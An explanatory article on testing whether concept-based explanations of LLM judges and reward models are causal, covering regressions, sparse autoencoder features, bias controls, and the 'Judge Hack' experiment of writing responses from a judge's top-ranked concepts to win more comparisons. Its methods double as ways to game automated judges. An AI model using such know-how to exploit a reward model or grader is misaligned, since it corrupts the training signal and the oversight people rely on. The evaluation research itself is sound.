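# Testing whether concept-based explanations identify what drives LLM judge decisions

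## What a concept explanation of a judge claims

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a response or to choose the better of two. Developers use such judges, and the related reward models, when they have more text to assess than people can read. A concept-based explanation of a judge names the human-readable properties of a response, such as depth of knowledge, directness or politeness, that supposedly lead the judge to prefer it. Such an explanation can read well and fit the data but still be wrong. Testing it means changing the named property and checking whether the verdict changes.

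### Judges, reward models and their uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two formats that most later work uses. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, and in pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems, while single-answer grading may miss subtle differences between two answers.

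A reward model does similar work without a grading prompt. In the standard design described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers take a pretrained LLM and replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a single number. They then train the model on pairs of responses so that the preferred response in each pair gets the higher number. A reward model usually gives no written reasons, and its criteria come from its training data, whereas an LLM judge takes its criteria from the prompt (*JudgeStealer*, 2026). The word "judge" on its own will cover both.

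Judges' verdicts are used in many decisions. Reward models supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards responses that score highly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied judges that pick one answer from several drafts for the same prompt. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide which examples go into a training set. The chosen answers and the newly trained models will tend to have more of whatever property the judge rewards.

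### Local and global explanations

A local explanation explains one decision. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that screens prompts for harm and wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The paper's method explains this verdict by two concepts that support it (cutting off heads, distressing imagery) and two that count against it (culinary context, genuine inquiry). A global explanation describes what a judge tends to do over many cases. The method builds one by merging the local explanations into a short list of rules.

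Other global explanations give each concept a weight. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) have an LLM propose concepts and mark which of two responses has more of each, then fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from those marks. The fitted number for a concept is its concept weight. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but received no weight in the explanation of human preferences.

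The same regression yields local explanations. Calderon and colleagues raise one concept's value by one step, hold the others fixed and calculate how much the predicted probability of a choice rises. They do this using only the regression, without rewriting any responses or querying the judge again.

### Plausible, predictive, causal

"This judge prefers answers that show depth of knowledge" can mean that depth is a believable reason for the verdicts, that depth predicts them, or that changing the depth of an answer changes them. Papers often conflate these claims, so it helps to consider them separately.

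An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and LLM judges are good at producing plausible explanations. Zheng and colleagues considered it an advantage that their judges give reasons along with scores. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models can produce coherent rationales that mislead people about what drove the decision. Asking people to rate explanations does not show which ones are misleading. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping human judgement out of tests of whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because a person who could tell would not need the explanation.

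Prediction is a stricter requirement. The regressions of Calderon and colleagues matched the choices of their LLM judges on 78 to 85% of response pairs held out from training, and those of two reward models on about 70%. The rules of Gajcin and colleagues agreed with one harm-detection judge on 71 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Gajcin and colleagues call this agreement "fidelity (faithfulness)", but agreement with a model's decisions does not establish what produced them.

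The causal claim is that changing the concept in a response changes the judge's decision. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind, either to a response or to the judge itself. From here on, faithfulness means the degree to which an explanation identifies what changes the judge's decision. It is a matter of degree because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so someone can always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the process. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation unsound if it includes factors that had no influence and incomplete if it omits factors that did.

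The causal claim is necessary for knowing what a model will learn from the judge or how to repair the judge, but not for forecasting verdicts on more data of the same kind. Calderon and colleagues state in their limitations section that their method "is not causal", and they offer the regression as a useful approximation when the relevant confounders are included.

### A judge that rewards only length

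A concept can predict a judge's decisions well without causing them. Suppose a judge scores answers only by length, giving one point for every 50 words. There are 100 questions, each with one answer of 200 words and one of 300, so the scores are always 4 and 6 and the longer answer always wins. In 80 of the pairs, the longer answer is also the deeper one, because people who know more tend to write more.

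The rule "the judge prefers the deeper answer" now correctly predicts 80 of 100 verdicts. A logistic regression with depth as its only concept (+1 if the first answer is deeper, −1 if the second is) gives depth a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, where zero would mean no association. Deeper answers also score higher on average, at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 compared with 4.4 for shallower ones, a gap of 1.2 points.

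An expert then replaces the vague sentences in a shallow 200-word answer with informed ones, keeping it at 200 words. The score stays at 4. The explanation was plausible and predicted well, but it is unsound because it cites depth and incomplete because it omits length.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, give the quantity that the expert's edit measures. For a single text x, the effect of changing a concept is the expected output of the model f after the change, minus f(x). In practice one estimates it by f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is a rewritten copy. The average effect over many texts is

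E[f | do(T = t′)] − E[f | do(T = t)],

where T is the concept, t and t′ are its old and new values, and "do" marks a value that someone has set, as opposed to one that came with the text. In the example this difference is 0. The 1.2 points came from comparing texts that happened to be deep with texts that happened to be shallow.

The regression would have caught the mistake here if length had been on its list of concepts, because length accounts for every verdict and the weight would move to it. Calderon and colleagues took a related precaution in the six of their eight domains that come from Reddit and Stack Overflow, where they paired responses of similar length. But researchers can only list or match the properties they have thought of. Gat and colleagues prove that for any explanation method computed purely from observed data, a hidden confounder can be added so that the method ranks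 the effects of two changes in the wrong order. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are among real judges.

Real judges are also less crude than the invented one, though some earlier judges were not much less so. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its list, which added no information. Two judges from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 more recent judges and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. This is somewhat reassuring, but the audit used a single grading prompt and measured correlation, whereas Zheng and colleagues intervened on the answers. A judge could reward padding and still show little correlation if long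 answers in the sample had other faults.

### The parts of a test

A test of the depth explanation starts by extracting the concepts, which here yields "depth". The tester then intervenes, adds controls, has the judge score the new responses and compares the results. In the invented case the scores might look like this:

| Response | Words | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 200 | low | 4.0 |
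| Rewritten for depth, length held fixed | 200 | high | 4.0 |
| Padded, depth held fixed | 300 | low | 6.0 |
| New response, writer told to consider depth | 320 | high | 6.4 |
| New response, writer told to consider tact | 310 | low | 6.2 |

The rewrite for depth is a counterfactual rewrite, meant to differ from the original in only one concept. The response whose writer was told to consider depth is a guided response. It scores 2.4 points higher than the unmodified response, and a tester who made only this comparison would report that the explanation had passed. The response about tact is a random-concept control, which uses the same intervention with a randomly chosen concept, and it scores 2.2 points higher than the unmodified response. Nearly all of the apparent effect of depth came from the writer writing more when given an instruction, and the remaining 0.2 points came from ten extra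 words.

Depth could still have raised the score through length, if asking for more depth produced a longer answer and the longer answer got a higher mark. Whether this supports the explanation depends on which effect the explanation is supposed to describe. Gat and colleagues distinguish the total effect of a concept, which includes whatever follows from it, from the direct effect, which one isolates by holding the intermediate steps fixed. If greater depth does make answers longer, the total effect in this example is positive and the direct effect is zero. Readers would naturally take "the judge rewards depth" as a claim about the direct effect, so the tester has to either hold length fixed or measure how much it changed.

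### Reading an effect from scores and choices

When a judge gives numerical scores, the effect is the difference between two scores, averaged over many prompts. For a standard reward model, only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt is meaningful. Training treats the probability that the first response is preferred to the second as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. A difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.88.

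An LLM judge's scores are often coarser than its scale allows. Landesberg had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values, which left 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates tied. Gondara and colleagues found that their three judges put most scores on multiples of five, making the 0–100 scale equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. A zero in the table above could therefore mean that depth has no effect, or that its effect is too small to move the score to the next multiple of five.

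When a judge gives two responses the same score, asking it to choose between them can show whether it can tell them apart. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found that the same model tied 59.8% of pairs when it scored the responses separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, the model nearly always chose one in direct comparison, and it chose the favoured one 78.5% of the time. Many of the tied scores therefore hid a real difference that the model could detect.

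A judge's choices can also reflect position, since many judges tend to favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. The departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. If the length-only judge breaks ties in favour of the first response, and the tester always puts the deeper 200-word rewrite first, the rewrite will beat the original every time even though depth has no effect on the judge.

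The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both orders, and treat inconsistent verdicts as a tie. Gondara and colleagues also estimate the size of the bias. They score each verdict from −2 to +2, with positive values favouring the first position. If q is the preference for a given response and b is the preference for the first position, the verdict is q + b when that response comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. For instance, verdicts of +2 and 0 give q = 1 and b = 1. b was −0.33 for two of their three judges and +0.89 for the third, so a tester cannot correct for the bias in advance by assuming it always has the same direction.

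The results then go into a win rate, the share of comparisons won plus half the share tied. A win rate of 50% means no preference either way. A guided response that wins 39 comparisons in 100, ties 60 and loses 1 has a win rate of 69%, the same as one that wins 69 and loses 31. In the first case the judge had no preference, or an inconsistent one, in most comparisons, while in the second it always preferred one response, which is a reason to report the ties as well. Ties also pull the win rate towards 50%, so Gondara and colleagues treat win rates as comparable within one judge but not between judges.

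Some changes in a judge's decisions are noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a flip rate of about 2.9% for one judge between identical runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. A tester can score the unmodified responses twice to estimate how large an effect must be to stand out from this noise. Repeated runs will not reveal position bias, however. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were almost perfectly consistent between runs but among the most biased by position.

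## How concepts are extracted and ranked

The explanation of the length-only judge had a single concept, depth, which someone had chosen by hand. Explanations of real judges can start with hundreds of candidate concepts. Researchers extract these from pairs of responses, then rank them by how well they predict the judge's choices. To extract the candidates, researchers can have an LLM read the pairs and propose concepts. They can also have an algorithm find recurring differences between numerical representations of the responses, then have an LLM name those differences.

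### Asking an LLM for concepts

Calderon and colleagues collected 800 pairs of responses in each of eight domains, including travel, law, software and safety. They used half of the pairs in each domain to find concepts and the other half to fit and test their regression. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all of the reading and labelling.

The model first labelled the user questions by topic and task so the researchers could group similar pairs. For each domain, it then read 300 batches of five examples and proposed ten concepts per batch that might explain why the user had preferred or rejected a response. In early trials it kept proposing the same general concepts, such as helpfulness, so for half of the batches the researchers listed ten of these in the prompt and asked for different ones.

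This gave up to 3,000 proposals per domain, many of them duplicates such as "relevance to user query" and "relevancy". The researchers reduced each word to its stem, flagged any two concepts that shared a stem, and asked an LLM whether the two meant the same thing. If so, they kept the more frequent one. This left 624 concepts. The researchers treated the 75 that appeared in at least four of the eight domains as shared, and the rest as specific to the domains where they appeared. The LLM then wrote a definition for each concept that describes what high and low scores mean. For specificity, a high score means detailed and precise information, and a low score means a vague or overly general response.

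Matching by stems misses synonyms with different roots. "Helpfulness" and "usefulness" share no stem, so the LLM never compared them. In the explanation of GPT-4o, the four highest-ranked shared concepts are helpfulness, usefulness, expertise and depth of knowledge, which arguably express only two ideas.

For every judge, the researchers used the same list of concepts, which Gemini had compiled using human preferences. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the human preferences with those of an LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found that the vast majority of the resulting concepts overlapped with the original ones. They suggest this is because people and the judge often choose the same response, and because the LLM that proposes concepts may rely more on the texts than on which one was preferred. They did not complete this comparison because of its cost.

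If the second reason is right, a concept's presence on the list shows only that an LLM proposed it as a plausible way for responses to differ. Evidence about a particular judge has to come from the regression, which can give weight only to concepts on the list. If a judge had an unusual criterion that an LLM would not propose, the explanation would omit it.

### From marks to weights

The next stage turns each pair of responses into a list of numbers, one per concept. Gemini first selects the concepts relevant to the question, and the others get a zero. Calderon and colleagues then try two ways of assigning values to the relevant concepts. In the comparative version, Gemini marks each concept +1 if the first response has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. It does this once for each order of the responses, and a concept gets 0 if the two answers conflict. In the scoring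 version, Gemini rates each response separately from 1 to 7 on each concept, and the value is the difference between the two ratings.

A logistic regression then predicts the judge's choice from these values. Each domain d has its own list of concept weights,

β⁽ᵈ⁾ = b + s⁽ᵈ⁾,

where b holds the weights that apply in every domain and s⁽ᵈ⁾ holds the adjustments for domain d. Concepts that are not shared have a zero in b. If x is the list of values for a pair, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first response is σ(β⁽ᵈ⁾·x). With y = 1 when the judge chose the first response and y = −1 when it chose the second, the loss for one pair is

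ℓ(y, β·x) = log(1 + exp(−y β·x)),

which is small when the regression gave a high probability to the response that the judge chose. The researchers look for the b and s⁽ᵈ⁾ that minimise

Σ_d [ Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, (b + s⁽ᵈ⁾)·xᵢ) + α Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, b·xᵢ) ] + λ_b‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s⁽ᵈ⁾‖₁.

The first term rewards good predictions within each domain. The second rewards good predictions from the shared weights without any adjustments, so that these weights can also be used in domains that were not in the training data. The last two terms penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This makes the regression sparse, because a concept that adds little to the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero.

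The researchers choose the strength of the penalties, which affects how many concepts appear in the explanation. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, raising λ_b from 1/128 to 1/8 cut the number of shared concepts with a non-zero weight from 55 to 17. They report that the leading concepts stayed roughly the same as the settings changed. This stability matters more for their purposes than the number of concepts.

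They rank concepts by lift, the relative increase in the predicted probability when a concept's value goes up by one. For a concept with weight w, in a pair where β·x = z,

lift = [σ(z + w) − σ(z)] / σ(z) ≈ (1 − σ(z)) w.

The approximation uses the slope of σ at z, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and works well because the weights in these regressions are all below 0.25 in absolute value. The researchers average over all pairs to get a single number per concept. Their data also include every pair with the two responses swapped, so a predicted probability of 0.7 always comes with one of 0.3, and the average of σ(z) is 0.5. The average lift is therefore about w/2.

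A weight of 0.12, for example, gives an average lift of 6%. Lift is a relative increase, so 6% raises a probability of 50% to only 53%. For a pair where the regression already predicts the first response with 90% probability, the same weight raises the prediction to only about 91%.

Synonyms can make the ranking arbitrary. Suppose that Gemini always gave expertise and depth of knowledge the same value. Weights of 0.2 and 0 would then produce the same predictions and the same penalty as weights of 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.1. Depth of knowledge could come first in the ranking or be missing from it, and the data would give no reason to prefer either result. In practice the values are not identical, but when two concepts nearly always occur together, small chance differences in the sample can decide which one gets the weight.

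### Checking Gemini's marks against people

The regression's only information about the responses comes from Gemini's marks, so Calderon and colleagues compared them with human marks. Six students each marked ten concepts on 40 pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.27 between two students and 0.33 between Gemini and the students' majority vote. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.27 would mean agreeing on about 56% of marks.

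The second number is higher, but this doesn't show that Gemini was better than the students, because a majority vote averages out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. A fairer comparison is the procedure that Calderon and Reichart had developed with Rotem Dror in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). For each human annotator, it estimates how often the LLM does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM. It then tests whether the LLM's rate is higher after adding a small allowance for the LLM being cheaper. An LLM that passes this test against at least half of the annotators counts as an acceptable replacement for them.

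Gemini passed, with an average advantage probability of 0.85, meaning that 85% of its marks were at least as close to the majority vote as an individual student's. Ties count in its favour, so the figure does not mean that 85% of its marks were correct.

The check therefore supports using Gemini instead of these students, but it is weaker evidence that anyone marked the concepts accurately. With agreement this low, concepts such as professionalism or authority may mean different things to different readers. Errors in the marks also tend to shrink a concept's weight, so a concept that strongly affects the judge's decisions but is hard to mark consistently can rank below one that has less effect but is easier to recognise.

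Another possible problem is that Gemini's overall preference for a response influences its marks on individual concepts. If it prefers an answer, it may mark that answer higher on expertise, clarity and tone. The regression would then partly be using one LLM's preferences to predict another's. It best predicted two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that made the marks, at 84.1% and 85.0%. However, the margin over other judges is small, and Gemini's choices might be easier to predict.

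### What predictive accuracy establishes

The regressions are about 80% accurate for the LLM judges and 70% for the two reward models, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Another judge's choices are a more demanding baseline, because most judges tend to prefer good answers and so often agree. Calderon and colleagues report how often each pair of judges made the same choice. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with worked examples in its prompt, matched 76.8% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 80.0% for the regression. The concepts therefore capture something about GPT-4o beyond what it shares with Gemini, but the gain in this comparison is about three percentage points.

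The regression predicted the choices of QRM, one of the two reward models, on 69.6% of pairs, well above the best LLM judge's 61.5%. But Skywork, the other reward model, matched QRM on 90.5%, so QRM's choices are quite predictable, and the two reward models share a good deal that the 624 concepts miss.

Accuracy also varies a lot by domain. For GPT-4o, it was 86.7% on UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts, but only 63.2% on legal questions. So an explanation of how GPT-4o judges legal advice is much less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

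The shared weights generalised well to new domains. When the researchers left one domain out of the training data and predicted it with the shared weights alone, average accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.2%. The weights are therefore unlikely to reflect only the quirks of a particular subreddit. They could still reflect a confounder present in every domain, such as longer or better-formatted answers looking more expert.

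High accuracy is also poor evidence for a particular ranking, because two explanations can rank quite different concepts highly and predict the judge almost equally well. A simpler regression with no domain-specific weights reached 77.7% accuracy on the familiar domains, less than a percentage point below the full version. Yet in the full version, domain-specific concepts are at or near the top of most domain rankings. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, real-world applicability and risk awareness rank highest on safety questions.

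### Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) adapts a method developed to study human preferences in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from embeddings instead of asking an LLM to propose concepts from the judge's choices. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar lists. Each response has an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a new list that represents how the two responses differ, but people cannot interpret it directly.

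A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites such a record in terms of a few features. An encoder first turns the 1,536 numbers into 32. The SAE then keeps only the largest of these, about four per pair on average, and sets the others to zero. A decoder tries to rebuild the original difference from the few that remain. In outline, if e is the difference between the embeddings,

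z = keep-largest(W₁e), ê = W₂z,

and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ to bring ê as close to e as possible. Since only about four features can describe any one pair, each feature tends to specialise in a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as refusing a request versus fulfilling it. The sign of a feature indicates which response has more of it. The judge's choices play no part in this training. (Researchers can also apply SAEs to the internal workings of a reward model, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025).)

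The usual alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embedding differences vary most. PCA gives every pair a value on every direction, so pairs with extreme values on one direction can differ in many other ways, which makes the directions hard to name.

Wedgwood and colleagues applied both methods to 27,734 pairs of responses from three collections of human preference data. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in each pair. They also tried "supervised" variants, which train a neural network to predict a judge's choices and then run PCA or an SAE on one of the network's inner layers. Each method produced 32 features, and a logistic regression on those features predicted the judge's choices. The table shows how many features had a description that passed the test explained below, and how well the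 regression predicted the choices, measured by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). AUC is the probability that the regression gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair where it won than in a randomly chosen pair where it lost.

| Method | Features with a passing description (of 32) | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
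| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE, keeping the 32 most predictive of 128 features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The SAE gave by far the most readable features and predicted the judges' choices almost as well as PCA. Movva and colleagues found much the same on seven sets of human preference data, where an average of 19.6 of 32 SAE features passed a similar test, compared with 4.9 for PCA. But the supervised methods predicted the judges far better. For GPT-5.1, they improved on guessing by 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the SAE. The readable features therefore miss much of what can be predicted about the judges' choices.

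Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to a non-linear relationship between the embeddings and the choices, which a logistic regression on SAE features cannot represent. Unlike the regression, the supervised networks also received the embedding of the user's prompt, so they could learn that a property matters for some questions and not for others. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt did not consistently improve their predictions, but they used a linear model of human preferences. Neither result shows how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

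The AUC for the SAE also overstates how well its readable explanation predicts, because the regression used all 32 features, including the 14 whose descriptions failed the test. The researchers do not report how well the other 18 would predict on their own.

These figures are not comparable with the 80% accuracy of the LLM-proposed concepts, because the data, judges and measure all differ. Both SAE studies also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness would dominate the choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their explanations therefore reveal little about the role of accuracy or factuality, which were among the top concepts that Calderon and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

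The researcher also chooses the number of features. On one dataset, Movva and colleagues got 24 distinct, well-described features from a 32-feature SAE and 72 from a 128-feature SAE. The features were fairly stable, since retraining with a different random seed or embedding model gave similar ones.

### Testing a feature's description

SAE features do not come with descriptions, so Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write them. They gave it the five pairs with the most extreme values of a feature and asked what distinguished the two responses. Five examples can suggest a pattern that does not hold more widely, so they tested each description on 100 other pairs with large values of the same feature. For each pair, GPT-5 mini decided which response fitted the description better, or that neither did. If the description is right, GPT-5 mini should choose the first response when the feature is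 positive and the second when it is negative.

The researchers used a permutation test to assess how well each feature matched the model's answers. They shuffled the feature's values among the 100 pairs many times and counted how often the shuffled values matched the answers as closely as the real values did. If this rarely happens, the match is unlikely to be luck. With 32 features to test, some would pass by luck at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0016.

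A description can pass the test while being only loosely related to its feature. With 100 pairs, a correlation of about 0.3 would be enough. The test pairs also all had large values, where the difference between the responses should be easiest to see. Movva and colleagues tested a broader sample of 300 pairs with any non-zero value and found an average correlation of 0.33 across all the SAE features, including those that failed. At that level, the description accounts for about 11% of the variation in the feature. The researchers advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of values.

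Some descriptions also combine several properties. One feature contrasts concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes with flexibility and embracing uncertainty. Even if this feature as a whole affected a judge's decisions, the description would not show whether measurability, tradition or confidence was responsible. Anyone testing the explanation by rewriting a response would have to decide which of these to change.

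Movva and colleagues also compared their features with the reasons people wrote for their own choices. For 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, an LLM matched the person's reason to at least one of the four features active in that pair. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it still found a match for 33.3%, so the 60.4% alone would overstate the evidence. The difference supports the plausibility of the features, but people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately, so a match does not establish that a feature caused the choice.

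### The length-controlled change in win rate

To rank the features, Wedgwood and colleagues estimate how much each one changes a response's predicted chance of winning, after allowing for length. For a given feature, they take the pairs where it is not zero and set D to 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. They also calculate the difference in word count between the two responses, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call it x. They then fit

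Pr(win) = σ(a + βD + γx),

where β captures the association with the feature and γ the association with length. The length-controlled change in win rate is the average over these pairs of

σ(a + β + γx) − σ(a + γx).

For example, if a = −0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, and the two responses have a typical relative length (x = 0), the difference is σ(0.2) − σ(−0.2), or about 0.10. The response with more of the feature would win about 55% of the time instead of 45%.

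Controlling for length would have caught the mistake about the length-only judge, but it does not address other confounders. The paper's main text describes the metric as holding other features constant, but the formula in its appendix includes only one feature and length. If concrete answers also tend to use more bullet points, and the judge favors bullet points, the metric will attribute their effect to concreteness. Calderon and colleagues' regression fits all concepts together, so it can separate two such concepts if both are on the list. It does this poorly when the concepts nearly always occur together, as expertise and depth of knowledge do.

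With this metric, Wedgwood and colleagues found that all three judges favoured concrete and measurable content over flexibility and uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured refusals of sensitive requests about four percentage points more than people did. GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response and people did not, a feature for fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing them was active. The researchers think this probably explains some of the difference. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not remove the refusals and check whether the preference for OpenAI's responses weakened.

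Their comparison on Reddit data needs more caution. They report that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs from two forums, one on academia and one on legal advice. Random choices would agree half the time, so GPT-5.1 would have to prefer the less popular comment quite systematically. Calderon and colleagues, who also drew legal questions from Reddit, found that GPT-4o agreed with users on 63.5% of pairs. They selected pairs differently, in particular by matching length, which might explain some of the difference. An error in how one of the datasets records the winner would also produce agreement as low as 30%, and it would reverse the Reddit users' apparent preferences. The finding that people like legal answers that point to outside resources while GPT-5.1 dislikes them depends on the winners being recorded correctly.

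Lift describes raising a concept by a step, and the length-controlled change in win rate describes flipping a feature from negative to positive, but both changes happen only inside a fitted formula, not in an experiment. Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not be causes of people's preferences, and Calderon and colleagues give a similar caution about their regression. The checks on annotation, prediction and feature descriptions don't intervene on concepts either, so Calderon and colleagues also had LLMs write new responses guided by the top-ranked concepts.

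## Writing new responses from the top-ranked concepts

Calderon and colleagues call this experiment Judge Hack. If a judge rewards the top-ranked concepts in its explanation, it should prefer answers written by a model instructed to use those concepts. The researchers choose the instruction and compare answers to the same question, so differences in the verdicts, beyond noise, are effects of the instruction. Attributing those differences to the concepts is harder, because the researchers control the text of the answers only indirectly, through the prompt.

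### The design

The three judges are two LLM judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and a reward model, QRM. QRM has 8 billion parameters and, at the time of the paper, was one of the two best models of its size on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. The generators, which write the responses, are two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The researchers refitted the regression for each judge on all available pairs except ties. They used the comparative marks (+1, 0 or −1), which had predicted the judges' decisions better than the 1–7 ratings. For each judge and domain, they took the four concepts with the largest weights. They then sampled 50 new queries from each of the eight domains, 400 in total, and had both generators answer them.

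For the unmodified response, the generator's prompt contained only the query and a request to respond to it. For the guided response, the prompt also contained the line "Please consider the following concepts when generating the response", followed by definitions of the four concepts. The random-concept control used the same line with four randomly selected domain-specific concepts. Each definition covers both high and low scores, and the prompt doesn't specify which to aim for.

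The published rankings indicate roughly which concepts the generators were asked to consider. On travel questions, the top four concepts for GPT-4o are helpfulness, value addition, informativeness and positive framing. For QRM they are focus, domain specificity, neutrality and topicality. These rankings come from a separate fit that used the 1–7 ratings and a stronger penalty on the shared weights, so the concepts in the prompts may differ somewhat.

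Each judge compared every guided response with the same generator's unmodified response to the same query. Since the generator was the same, GPT-4o, for example, could not favour the guided response simply because another OpenAI model wrote it. The 400 queries, two generators, two kinds of instruction and three judges gave 4,800 comparisons.

The LLM judges could not declare a tie, so a tie in the results means that a judge's choice changed when the order of the responses was swapped. Under the judging prompt, the judges had to choose the response that better follows the query, is higher in quality and gives more accurate and relevant information. They also had to ignore length and position.

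### The results

The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the guided responses won, tied or lost against the unmodified ones. "Explanation" means the four top-weighted concepts.

| Judge | Generator | Concepts | Win | Tie | Lose | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | Explanation | 76.2 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | Random | 51.5 | 27.3 | 21.2 | 65.1 |
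| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Explanation | 46.9 | 33.0 | 20.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Random | 27.7 | 32.8 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Explanation | 38.8 | 59.8 | 1.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Random | 27.0 | 63.2 | 9.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Explanation | 20.1 | 74.6 | 5.3 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Random | 13.9 | 63.7 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
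| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | Explanation | 54.7 | 0.7 | 44.5 | 55.1 |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | Random | 43.5 | 1.3 | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Explanation | 49.7 | 0.8 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Random | 35.8 | 0.5 | 63.7 | 36.0 |

For each pairing of judge and generator, these figures allow the explanation's win rate to be compared with 50%, which would mean a tie with the unmodified response, and with the win rate for random concepts. The last column below shows the effect of random concepts alone, which equals the difference between the two comparisons.

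| Judge | Generator | Explanation minus 50% | Explanation minus random | Random minus 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | +35.9 | +20.8 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +13.4 | +19.3 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | +18.7 | +10.1 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +7.4 | +11.6 | −4.2 |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | +5.1 | +11.0 | −5.9 |
| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.1 | +14.1 | −14.0 |

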